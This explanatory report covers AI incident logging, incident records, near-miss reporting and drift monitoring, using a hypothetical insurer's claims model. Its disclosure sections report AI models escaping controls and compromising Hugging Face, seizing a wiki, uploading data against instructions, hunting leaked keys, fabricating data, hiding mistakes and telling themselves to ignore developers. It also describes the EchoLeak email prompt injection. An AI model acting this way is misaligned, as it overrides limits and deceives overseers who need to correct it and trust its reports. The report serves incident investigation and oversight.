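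The researchers apply their method to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public notices describe what happened but not why the model complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised that the text came from elsewhere and followed it anyway. To find out, and to judge whether the fix was sufficient, outsiders would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the change log of Copilot's defences.

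Public incident collections rarely record how an AI agent failed, so Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Their labels explicitly mark missing information. This is sensible for company logs too, since an empty field could mean either that no tool was used or that nobody recorded its use.

How much keeping all these records improves investigations is unknown. Ezell and colleagues argue from examples and from other industries, but did not test whether fuller logs help investigators find the right cause more often. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent".

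### Following a trace across companies

When one program calls another, it can send the trace identifier with the request, and the second program then writes the same identifier into its own log. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has defined a common format for sending it. The format contains the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling step and a marker for whether the caller is keeping a record.

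This is enough inside the insurer, but it often stops working once a request reaches the model provider, which may start its own trace and will rarely open its logs to customers. The two companies can still exchange reference numbers. Ezell and colleagues mention that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier so that the company can find the matching records. If the insurer bought its claims tool from a software firm that rents the model, the insurer has only the software firm's number. The insurer's contract with that firm should then require it to store the model provider's number next to its own.

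Linked entries are still hard to search if components use different names for the same thing, such as "model", "engine" and "deployment". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* provides shared names for data on inputs and outputs, numerical measurements, model calls and agent steps. The record of a single timed step is called a span, and the identifiers described above link spans into a trace.

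These names are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover calls to models, are marked "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes between versions. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search under the new name misses every older entry. Versions 1.38 to 1.41 added or changed names for tool calls, document retrieval and the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting models to tools. Software that followed version 1.36 or earlier keeps the old names until somebody switches it over. Two of the insurer's teams could therefore use the same tool and produce logs that don't match.

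Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. The conventions are still a better starting point than private names, as long as each log entry records which version it follows. But logs that use shared names can still be incomplete. Many tracing tools leave out the text of prompts and answers by default because it may contain personal data. At the insurer, the log would then lack the page with the amendment.

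### What the draft standards ask for

An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and a European one, EN 18229-1, are in preparation. The European standard is meant to help providers of high-risk systems comply with the logging rules in the EU's AI Act. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, it connects the technical specification in the international standard to the law.

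CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a draft from November 2025, allows a log entry to include a timestamp, its source, a code for the type of event, the content and a severity level, but much less is compulsory. Organisations must select events according to risk, document their reasons for logging some events and leaving out others, and be able to link entries where this is relevant, feasible and necessary to manage risk. This flexibility is understandable because, according to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. But it also means that two companies could follow the standard and produce logs that nobody can compare.

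VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, gives more detail on the log contents set out in the draft. Most concern errors: codes, messages, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and notices to users. The draft also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The windscreen refusal produced no error code, so an insurer that concentrates on the error fields would not know whether the model received the amendment. However, user requests and their outcomes are also among the draft's triggers for an entry, so an insurer can build the record shown above within the standard.

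The European draft standard *prEN 18229-1* (CEN, May 2026) ties traceability under the AI Act to one check. An authority or the provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than an investigator would like, because a system can pass the check and still refuse valid claims. More usefully, the draft's definition of an "event" includes an expected change that does not happen, such as a policy search that should have returned an amendment but did not.

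Neither text was final in June 2026. Smith reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists 27 July as the closing date for voting on the European draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, has since listed the international text as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" and the European version as a final draft. The label suggests that ISO has published the standard or is about to, but doesn't confirm it.

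The European timetable has probably slipped. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of having the key AI Act standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, but CEN's catalogue lists EN 18229-1 for publication on 30 May 2027. Companies can use both drafts as checklists now, but they gain a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only after the EU has cited a finished European standard in its Official Journal.

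### How much to store, and for how long

Storage is cheap for the insurer. If each draft and its documents take up 200 kilobytes, a year's 104,000 drafts total about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A consumer chatbot with five million conversations of that size a day would fill a terabyte in the same day, so its operator will want to keep only a sample.

Random sampling works well for estimating error rates but poorly for investigating complaints. If the insurer kept one trace in ten, there would be a 10% chance that it still had the record when the windscreen customer appealed. The components must also agree on which traces to keep. If each of the five made its own random choice, only about one task in 100,000 would leave a complete trace. The marker that travels with the trace identifier exists partly to prevent this.

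A company can instead keep every trace that looks risky and a sample of the rest. Suppose the insurer keeps all refusals and one in ten payments, and later finds 60 wrong refusals and seven wrong payments. Each payment in the sample stands for ten, so the estimate is 60 + 70 = 130 errors. The 70 is rough, and the true number of wrong payments could easily be 40 or 120. Keeping only the traces in which some component reported an error would save more space, but it would lose the failures that no component reported.

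Another compromise is to keep the short fields for every task and the full text for some. The investigator would then know that the model changed on 7 September, but for most claims they could not check whether the amendment was in the input. CEN's draft of the international standard also warns that logging can slow a system down, and requires documentation of what the system does when the log's memory is full. A system that silently stops logging under heavy load loses its records when faults are most likely.

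Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the company should regularly deposit the latest hash with somebody else, such as its auditor. This method cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. An agent with permission to edit files might also delete its own log, so the log should be stored where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

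How long to keep logs depends on how long errors take to surface. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected violations of its usage policies. The windscreen customer appealed after 38 days. Under that default, a provider would have deleted its copy eight days earlier, and the insurer could not have used its request number to retrieve it. Some customers also have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it. These agreements give customers more privacy but prevent a full investigation by the provider.

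Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for a standard period that the company can extend when an investigation begins, and longer for riskier uses such as financial decisions or purchases. CEN's draft of the European standard bases the period on the harm, and if the harm is irreversible, logs must be kept until someone can identify and attribute it. For the insurer, a sensible minimum is the time customers have to appeal plus the time the company needs to investigate, subject to any periods set by law.

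### Privacy, secrets and staff

The full record of a claim contains a customer's name, address and perhaps medical details. It may also contain trade secrets, such as the insurer's prompts or its rules for detecting fraud. The provider's reasoning traces and scaffolding code are often confidential too. A log that can show whether a handler introduced an error can also be used to rank handlers by speed.

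The 40 seconds in the sample record illustrate the last problem. Nobody reads 34 pages in that time, and if most approvals are this quick, human review is not catching much. But the handler may have known the policy already, or may have had 90 claims to finish that day. If managers use the figure to discipline people, staff can leave the screen open longer or make a trivial edit to each draft, and the field will stop being useful. The insurer could replace names with codes and use the data only to investigate the system, but it would then be harder to discover that a new employee had never been trained.

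Redaction, the removal of sensitive details, does the least damage when the company replaces each detail with the same code throughout the logs. An investigator can then connect entries about the same customer, though whoever holds the key can identify that customer. Deleting details is riskier, because a program that strips all names, addresses and dates would also remove the amendment's start date, on which the windscreen claim depended. In an attack like EchoLeak, it might remove part of the hidden instruction. If the company deletes every sign of a customer's language or origin, it can no longer compare error rates between groups.

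Tiered access keeps the full record but restricts who can open it. Team managers might see only the short fields, while a few investigators can open the full text after entering a reason, which the system also logs. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar arrangement between companies, with redacted logs in the incident report and fuller ones for investigators on request. For severe cases, they suggest supervised access to the model itself. Restricted access slows investigations, as Anthropic's engineers found in 2025. It also makes it hard for outsiders to check an investigation, so Ezell and colleagues want investigators to publish part of the data or report regularly on trends.

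Aggregation protects people best but loses the most information. The insurer could delete the individual records and keep weekly counts of refusals and successful appeals by team, claim type and model version. Those counts might show that successful appeals over windscreen claims rose after 7 September. They could not show that the extra cases all involved amendments, because nobody had thought to count amendments separately, and the insurer could not do so after deleting the records.

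## When does a failure become an incident record, and who learns from it?

When the windscreen customer appealed, the insurer could have paid her, apologised and closed the file. That would have been decent service, but the other 19 teams would never have heard of the case. They can learn from it only if somebody decides it deserves an incident record and writes one.

### From a complaint to a closed record

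The insurer learns of a failure from a customer's complaint, an override (a handler changes what the model drafted) or an alert from a monitoring program. A handler can override a bad draft within minutes, whereas the windscreen appeal took 38 days. Alerts can be as quick as overrides, but they cover only what somebody thought to measure. Sidhu and colleagues add that the provider and the deployer may both be unable to detect a failure whose effects are spread thinly over many people. Reports from those people are then the only way to find it.

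The next step is triage, a quick first decision about what kind of report has come in and how urgent it is. The person doing it asks whether the system made an error, whether the fault is still active, whether it could affect anyone else, and who needs to know that day. The windscreen customer had her money by 29 October, but the case remained urgent because the model that refused her claim was still drafting decisions.

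Triage often falls to the security team, which is used to looking for attackers. Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, forecasts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies, including misguided behaviour by the AI, rather than from attacks. According to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, he wants companies to name people in advance from the legal, compliance and personnel departments, the business side and the model's owners. Such a group can't meet to review 20 or 40 wrong drafts a week, but one trained person could sort the reports daily and convene the group for the serious or unclear ones.

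An incident record should have separate fields for the harm so far, the worst plausible harm if the fault continues, and the number of people the fault could affect. The worst plausible harm should decide who hears about it. The harm to the windscreen customer was small and the company could reverse it, so a scale based on harm done would put her case near the bottom. But the same fault in a travel policy could leave someone abroad without cover for a hospital bill. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also proposes fields for how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. Sidhu and colleagues note that reporters may not know such details at first and could add them later.

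Whoever triages the failure should stop routine deletion of the relevant logs the same day, even if the cause is still unclear, and ask the provider to do the same.

Forms differ in how much detail about causes they require at first. The European Commission's draft template initially calls for only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to a final report. The OECD's framework includes detailed causal categories from the start, such as overreliance, misuse and human error. The Commission's approach suits the insurer better, because nobody knew on 22 October that a model update was the cause, and a compulsory "cause" field would have produced a guess. However, Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. A simple compromise is to let staff mark a cause as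 unknown, suspected or confirmed.

To fix the amendment fault, the insurer can send all claims with amendments to people while its engineers rearrange the model's input so that amendments come first. It should also help customers who accepted a wrong refusal. Staff can search the log for every refusal since 7 September on a policy with an amendment, and reopen those cases without waiting for an appeal.

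Then somebody must check that the repair worked. A good start is to run the saved claims through the new set-up many times, and staff should include claims without amendments in case the change makes the model miss something else. The insurer then has to wait, for a time that depends on how often the fault used to appear. If the fault appeared once a month on average and the repair had failed, the chance of seeing no faults for *t* months would be e^(−*t*), which is 37% after one month and 5% after three. The amendment fault added about 20 wrong drafts a week, so the insurer would know within a week or two. A rule that closes every record after 30 days would be too early for rare faults.

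### Fields that make records comparable

The motor, home and travel teams had filed the amendment fault under "wrong refusal", "overpayment" and "complaint". The table shows how their cases would look on a shared form.

| Field | Motor | Home | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Valid windscreen claim refused | Excluded flood damage paid | Valid cancellation claim refused |
| Harm so far | Customer paid six weeks late | Company lost £2,100 | Customer still out of pocket |
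| Found through | Appeal | Monthly audit | Complaint |
| Happened | 14 September | 10 September | About 20 September (estimated) |
| Noticed | 22 October | 5 October | 12 October |
| System and task | Claims tool, draft decision | Claims tool, draft decision | Claims tool, draft decision |
| Model version | 7 September | 7 September | 7 September |
| Error | Policy amendment not applied | Policy amendment not applied | Policy amendment not applied |
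| Cause | Model update (suspected) | Unknown | Unknown |

The version and the error connect the three cases. Software can copy the version from the trace, but a person has to describe the error. Those descriptions can connect cases only if all teams choose from the same short list. A free-text box can hold any other details.

The two dates give the time to detection, which was 38 days for the motor team and 25 for the home team. Dates also need definitions, because the "end date" in the Commission's template could, as Sidhu and colleagues note, mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They mention that each date could be marked as known, estimated or unknown.

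The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its form for reporting cyberattacks in 2026 for the same reason. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that the form now uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. When two organisations describe what they saw in the same terms, analysts can more easily recognise that the attacks belong to one campaign and warn other likely targets. It is too early to tell whether the agency now links more attacks.

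Once the three cases look alike, the insurer should link them to one parent record for the fault and keep a separate record for each case under it. It can then count both faults and affected claims without deciding whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

Merging cases is also risky. If Anthropic had put all the complaints of August 2025 into one record called "Claude has got worse", that record would have covered three separate faults, and staff might have closed it after fixing only the first. Staff should merge cases when the evidence points to the same cause, not because the complaints sound similar, and they should be able to undo the merge.

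### Why near misses matter

Suppose handlers correct three-quarters of the wrong drafts before any letter goes out. The insurer then has 15 near misses and five incidents in a normal week, and 30 and ten after the faulty update. If it counted only incidents, it would have to set its alarm at 12 to keep false alarms below 1%, and it would then catch the update in only 30% of weeks. Counting near misses as well brings that back to 91%.

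The real advantage would be larger, because near misses are on record the same day, while most incidents surface weeks later, if at all. The calculation assumes that the errors handlers catch in drafts have the same causes as the ones they miss. It also assumes that the count includes only corrections that changed the decision. Handlers often edit drafts for tone, and counting those edits would make the near misses hard to identify.

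The insurer's software can record an override automatically, but other near misses leave no such record. For example, a handler might see that an agent is about to pay the wrong garage and cancel the task without saying why. The company learns of these near misses only if people report them. Established high-risk industries have systems for collecting near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

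One good reason people keep quiet is the effort of reporting. CISA estimates that its cyber form takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather information. At that rate, reporting the insurer's 30 near misses a week would take 15 hours. With a button on the approval screen that attaches the trace, and one question to answer, it would take a few minutes in all. Some staff also lack the technical knowledge to describe what went wrong, and Sidhu and colleagues note that little research exists on how to help them.

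It is harder to stop blame from discouraging reports. A handler who reports approving a wrong refusal after 40 seconds also admits that she didn't read the file. Her manager may also prefer a low count, particularly if the company compares teams by number of incidents.

Companies also worry that a record could be used against them in court. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a commentary by a law firm, advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate to preserve legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers from disclosure. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but the travel team can't learn from a report that only lawyers may circulate. One solution is to keep the facts (version, error, remedy) in a record that every team can read and put the legal assessment elsewhere. In US law, privilege doesn't cover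 the underlying facts anyway.

### The aviation model and its limits

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

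The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, funds it, and the space agency NASA has run it since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts remove the names, warn the responsible organisations of urgent hazards and put reports in a public database.

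Pilots are unlikely to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences, so the reports go to NASA, which can't. The FAA has promised not to use them for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days and has a clean recent record, which gives pilots a personal incentive to report their mistakes.

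An insurer could copy much of this. Its internal audit team, rather than line managers, could receive the reports, remove the names and send a monthly digest to all 20 teams. The company could promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report within ten days.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways, though. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, while a handler who approves a fluent but wrong refusal may not notice the mistake. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but no agency can promise an AI company that its customers won't sue. Aircraft of one type change little over the years, and crews everywhere use the same vocabulary. An AI model may change within weeks, so the lesson from a near miss can be out of date before anyone reads it.

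Even in aviation, voluntary reports don't show how common a problem is. If the insurer's management asks staff to report more and the number of reports doubles, the model may be as good as before. Reported near misses are best for discovering kinds of failure, and automatically logged overrides are better for tracking how often failures happen.

### What OpenAI discloses, and who decides

AI developers face the same questions with more at stake. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped its controls and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models accessed a limited amount of private data. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that OpenAI called this the most severe activity of its kind by its models to date.

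Early in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The takeover did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

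Resemblance to an earlier failure is a weak reason not to record a new one. A repeated failure may need no second explanation, but it shows that the fault is still there or that an earlier fix failed. In the insurer's system, the wiki failure would have been a new case under an existing parent record.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing "misalignment", which it defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (IANS, *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*).

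Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a process in which any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether the public should be told, and assign the case to one of three tracks.

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
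|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, possibly with notice to third parties | No fixed timetable |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, though security and legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants a case disclosed and is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

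Six reports came with the framework. In October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded task material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. In April 2026, a group of agents told to use only local files put a workbook on the public internet so that its other members could fetch it. Models in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software repository. Another model looked for access keys that strangers had left in public code, and invented earnings figures when it failed to get the real ones.

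The remaining two reports concern concealment. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and made up missing historical data. An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions to itself, including one to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries with such text. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company saw no such behaviour in the Astra model it released publicly.

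The oldest of these events happened about 11 months before the public learned of it, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed in the last six months. Staff may have noticed the October upload only in the spring, in which case most of the delay was in detection. Reporting the dates of both the event and its discovery would show whether this was the case.

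The main objection to the framework is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. Its own teams do the review, and appeals go to its leadership, who have commercial reasons to prefer silence and who knew about the wiki. Before publication, Fortune (2026) quoted Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, as saying that voluntary disclosure "has its limits", that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events, and that expanding those laws would be a more durable solution.

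OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the timetable's track for complex cases with third parties, the only track without a deadline. So the company has promised no date for the cases that matter most to outsiders. Outsiders also can't see how many cases employees flagged and reviewers turned down. OpenAI could publish those numbers, and let an outside auditor read a sample of the rejected cases, without revealing any secrets.

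In OpenAI's defence, no law or industry standard required it to publish these six cases, and the framework favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. It also warns that the six reports are not a complete list and do not show how often its models misbehave.

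Outsiders have provided part of the missing check. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported them. But outsiders can report only the damage they can see, which excludes models deceiving their developers inside a laboratory.

### What the US agencies ask for

A month later, on 16 October, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary guidance on such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

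The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The policies, controls or measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

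The AI system is the source of the damage in these incidents, whereas a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The damage need not involve computers. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical equipment.

The definition fits OpenAI's shared workbook well, because the agents had been told to use only local files. It doesn't fit the insurer's windscreen refusal, where the model made an error within its task but didn't overstep a limit. The payment agent's duplicate £640 payment is borderline, because nobody told it to pay again but the sum may not count as significant. An attack like EchoLeak, which hides instructions in an email, falls outside the definition because the attacker directed the system, though someone whose data leaked would see little difference. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for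 rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to deployers. They ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work, so two laboratories could follow the guidance and rate the same event differently. The agencies also want a way for affected outsiders to report incidents. The owners of a dormant wiki would have found this useful.

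According to National Law Review's summary of evidence practices, investigators should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, which tools it called and how it reasoned. They should also keep the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and intermediate versions, the test environment, and actions that a control rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. Rejected actions are often near misses, but they are easy to discard because they had no effect.

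To establish the cause, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, which reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Investigators should also find out whether similar agents took part or had the same control failure. When organisations report voluntarily, the agencies want them to describe and explain the unsanctioned actions, not just list the compromised systems.

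Before restarting the agents, the operator should check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's steps, and record who decided to resume and what risk remains. For incidents during training, the agencies add that recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later, as happened with the model that learned to hide its intention to cheat.

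The organisation should then notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including owners of systems the agent used only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their investigators. Once it has met its legal duties, it can send incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. Neither agency regulates AI companies, so their role resembles NASA's in aviation, but voluntary guidance cannot by itself grant immunity. It may even increase companies' legal exposure because, according to the National Law Review commentary, courts will probably use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want details made public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

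Official guidance may later cover ordinary failures such as the windscreen refusal. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants asked for common formats for incident records and better preservation of evidence. NIST now plans to revise its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity and possibly another on harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

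### What public databases can and cannot count

The AI Incident Database has 233 entries for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Whether AI became more dangerous depends on how much people used it, which nobody has counted for either year. If use doubled, the number of incidents per use fell by 22%, but if it grew by a quarter, the rate rose by 24%.

The entries also depend on what becomes public. The database accepts submissions from anyone and has a leaderboard to encourage them, so a few active contributors can raise the total. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches reputable news media. Both collections will include a chatbot that insults a celebrity but will probably miss 20 wrong insurance refusals a week. Late disclosure also distorts the yearly figures. For example, OpenAI's model made its upload in October 2025, but the public could not have known about it that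 year.

Articles about the same event can be categorised differently, even within one collection. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) groups news articles about research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The OECD's monitor labelled one article "complementary information", meaning background, and another a "hazard", so counting hazards by article would give a different result from counting them by event.

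The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) shows the opposite problem, with one entry covering losses by users around the world. The page marks both its summary and the reasoning behind its "incident" label as AI-generated. Automation is a reasonable way to handle thousands of articles, but researchers who need the facts of a case should read the original reports.

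These collections are still useful for learning what kinds of failure occur. Sidhu and colleagues cite studies that used them to find recurring types of harm and to compare the risks developers expected with what happened. Before the insurer lets an agent delete anything or make payments, it could do something similar on a small scale by reading about systems with the same permissions that went wrong.

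## How can drift be detected when correct answers come late or never?

The insurer took 25 days to notice one error from the September update and 38 to notice another, and it may never hear about wrong refusals that customers accept. To detect drift sooner, the company needs signals that don't depend on knowing the correct answers, and it needs people to work out the correct answer in a limited number of cases.

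### Three causes of drift

Each cause of drift needs its own signal, because a signal that reveals one cause may show nothing when another is at work.

| What changes | Example at the insurer | Signal that reveals it | Signals that can stay normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | After a storm, more claims concern floods | Share of each claim type | Results on fixed test claims |
| Relation between inputs and correct answers | A court rules that policies must cover e-scooter damage, which the company used to exclude | Fresh human checks under the current rules, appeals | Share of each claim type, results on old test claims |
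| Model | The provider replaces the model | Results on fixed test claims | Share of each claim type |

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in the inputs "covariate shift", a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers "concept drift", and a change in the mix of correct answers "label shift". Label shift happens, for example, when more patients have flu in winter.

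One proposal is for hospitals to replace occasional manual reviews with formal tests. A hospital would first test whether its data had changed. If so, it would test whether the model's performance had fallen by more than a margin fixed in advance, and then look for the patients most affected. For example, with a baseline accuracy of 90% and a margin of two points, it would act only on good evidence that accuracy had fallen below 88%. This avoids alarms over harmless changes, such as a new group of patients on whom the model works just as well.

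The scheme covers predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, but not language models. A company that rents a model should test its performance even when the inputs look the same, because the provider may have changed the model. The paper argues for the scheme without trialling it, so it does not show that hospitals with such tests catch more failures. It cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

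### Changes in the inputs

Lenders have long watched for changes in who applies for credit, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) lists "stability indices" among their usual monitoring tools. The population stability index compares the share of cases in each class during a baseline period, *e*, with the current share, *a*:

PSI = sum over all classes of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Suppose the insurer's claims are normally 50% motor, 30% home and 20% travel, and this week they are 40%, 30% and 30%.

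Motor: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) ≈ 0.022

Home: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0

Travel: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.041

The total is about 0.06. By convention, analysts treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so no alarm would go off even though travel claims have grown by half, from 400 to 600 a week. That growth matters if the model performs worst on travel claims.

The customary level is also the same however many cases there are. Among 2,000 claims, chance would almost never produce a shift this large. But a single team that sorts its 100 weekly claims into ten classes would get an index of about 0.09 on average from chance alone. Here too, the alarm level should be based on past weeks, and staff should also check each class separately.

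When only the model changes, the index doesn't detect it. The shares remain 50%, 30% and 20%, so every term is 0 × ln(1) and the index is zero, even though the number of wrong drafts doubles. Applying the index to the model's outputs doesn't help much either. Suppose the model normally refuses 20% of claims, and the update adds 15 wrong refusals and five wrong payments a week. The share of refusals rises to 20.5%, which gives an index of about 0.00015. The index would detect a sudden jump in refusals to half of all claims, but it misses errors that barely change the share of refusals.

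### Fixed test prompts

To detect a change in the model, the insurer can keep the inputs constant. Staff choose a few hundred old claims with settled answers, store the exact text that the model received, and send it again every night with the same settings. If the results change more than usual, the cause must be the model, the provider's servers or the insurer's own software. Nightly tests may be too frequent or not frequent enough, and the practitioners Rao and colleagues consulted had not settled how often to monitor.

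The choice of test claims matters more than their number. If 300 claims resemble ordinary work, the model will get about three wrong before the update and six after it, a difference that could easily be chance. A set of 50 claims with policy amendments would show the change much more clearly. The new version missed the amendment in 11 of 20 attempts at the windscreen claim, and at that rate it would fail on about 27 of the 50. But someone has to think of including amendments first, so it is sensible to add a few claims to the set after every incident.

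*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for managing language-model systems, measures the effect of an update by the probability that a request gets a different outcome from the new version:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

Suppose an update corrects 15 of 1,000 test claims but gets 15 others wrong that were previously right. Accuracy is unchanged, but D is 3%, and somebody should read those 30 claims. D does not count a change in content if the type of outcome stays the same, such as a refusal that now gives an invented reason. *RADE* therefore pairs D with a correctness check and recommends using a fresh set of test cases alongside the fixed one. The insurer needs both sets, because some of its stored answers would be wrong after the court ruling on e-scooters.

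A model can also give different answers to the same input. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT versions in which the same version gave a different answer on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. A D of 3% might therefore come from this variation alone. The insurer should run the set several times while the model is stable to measure how much the results vary.

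### Unannounced changes in rented models

AI providers tell customers little about changes to their models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine providers. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. Eight providers keep a public change log, yet fewer than half describe how the behaviour of existing versions has changed. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one in the published safety tests. One person scored the providers, though a co-author audited the evidence.

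Customers can cheaply detect many changes themselves. With each answer, some services return the logarithms of the model's highest probabilities for the next piece of text. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (each is one model offered by one company). They compared the average logarithms from each 24 responses with those from the next 24, and counted a change only when the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual range.

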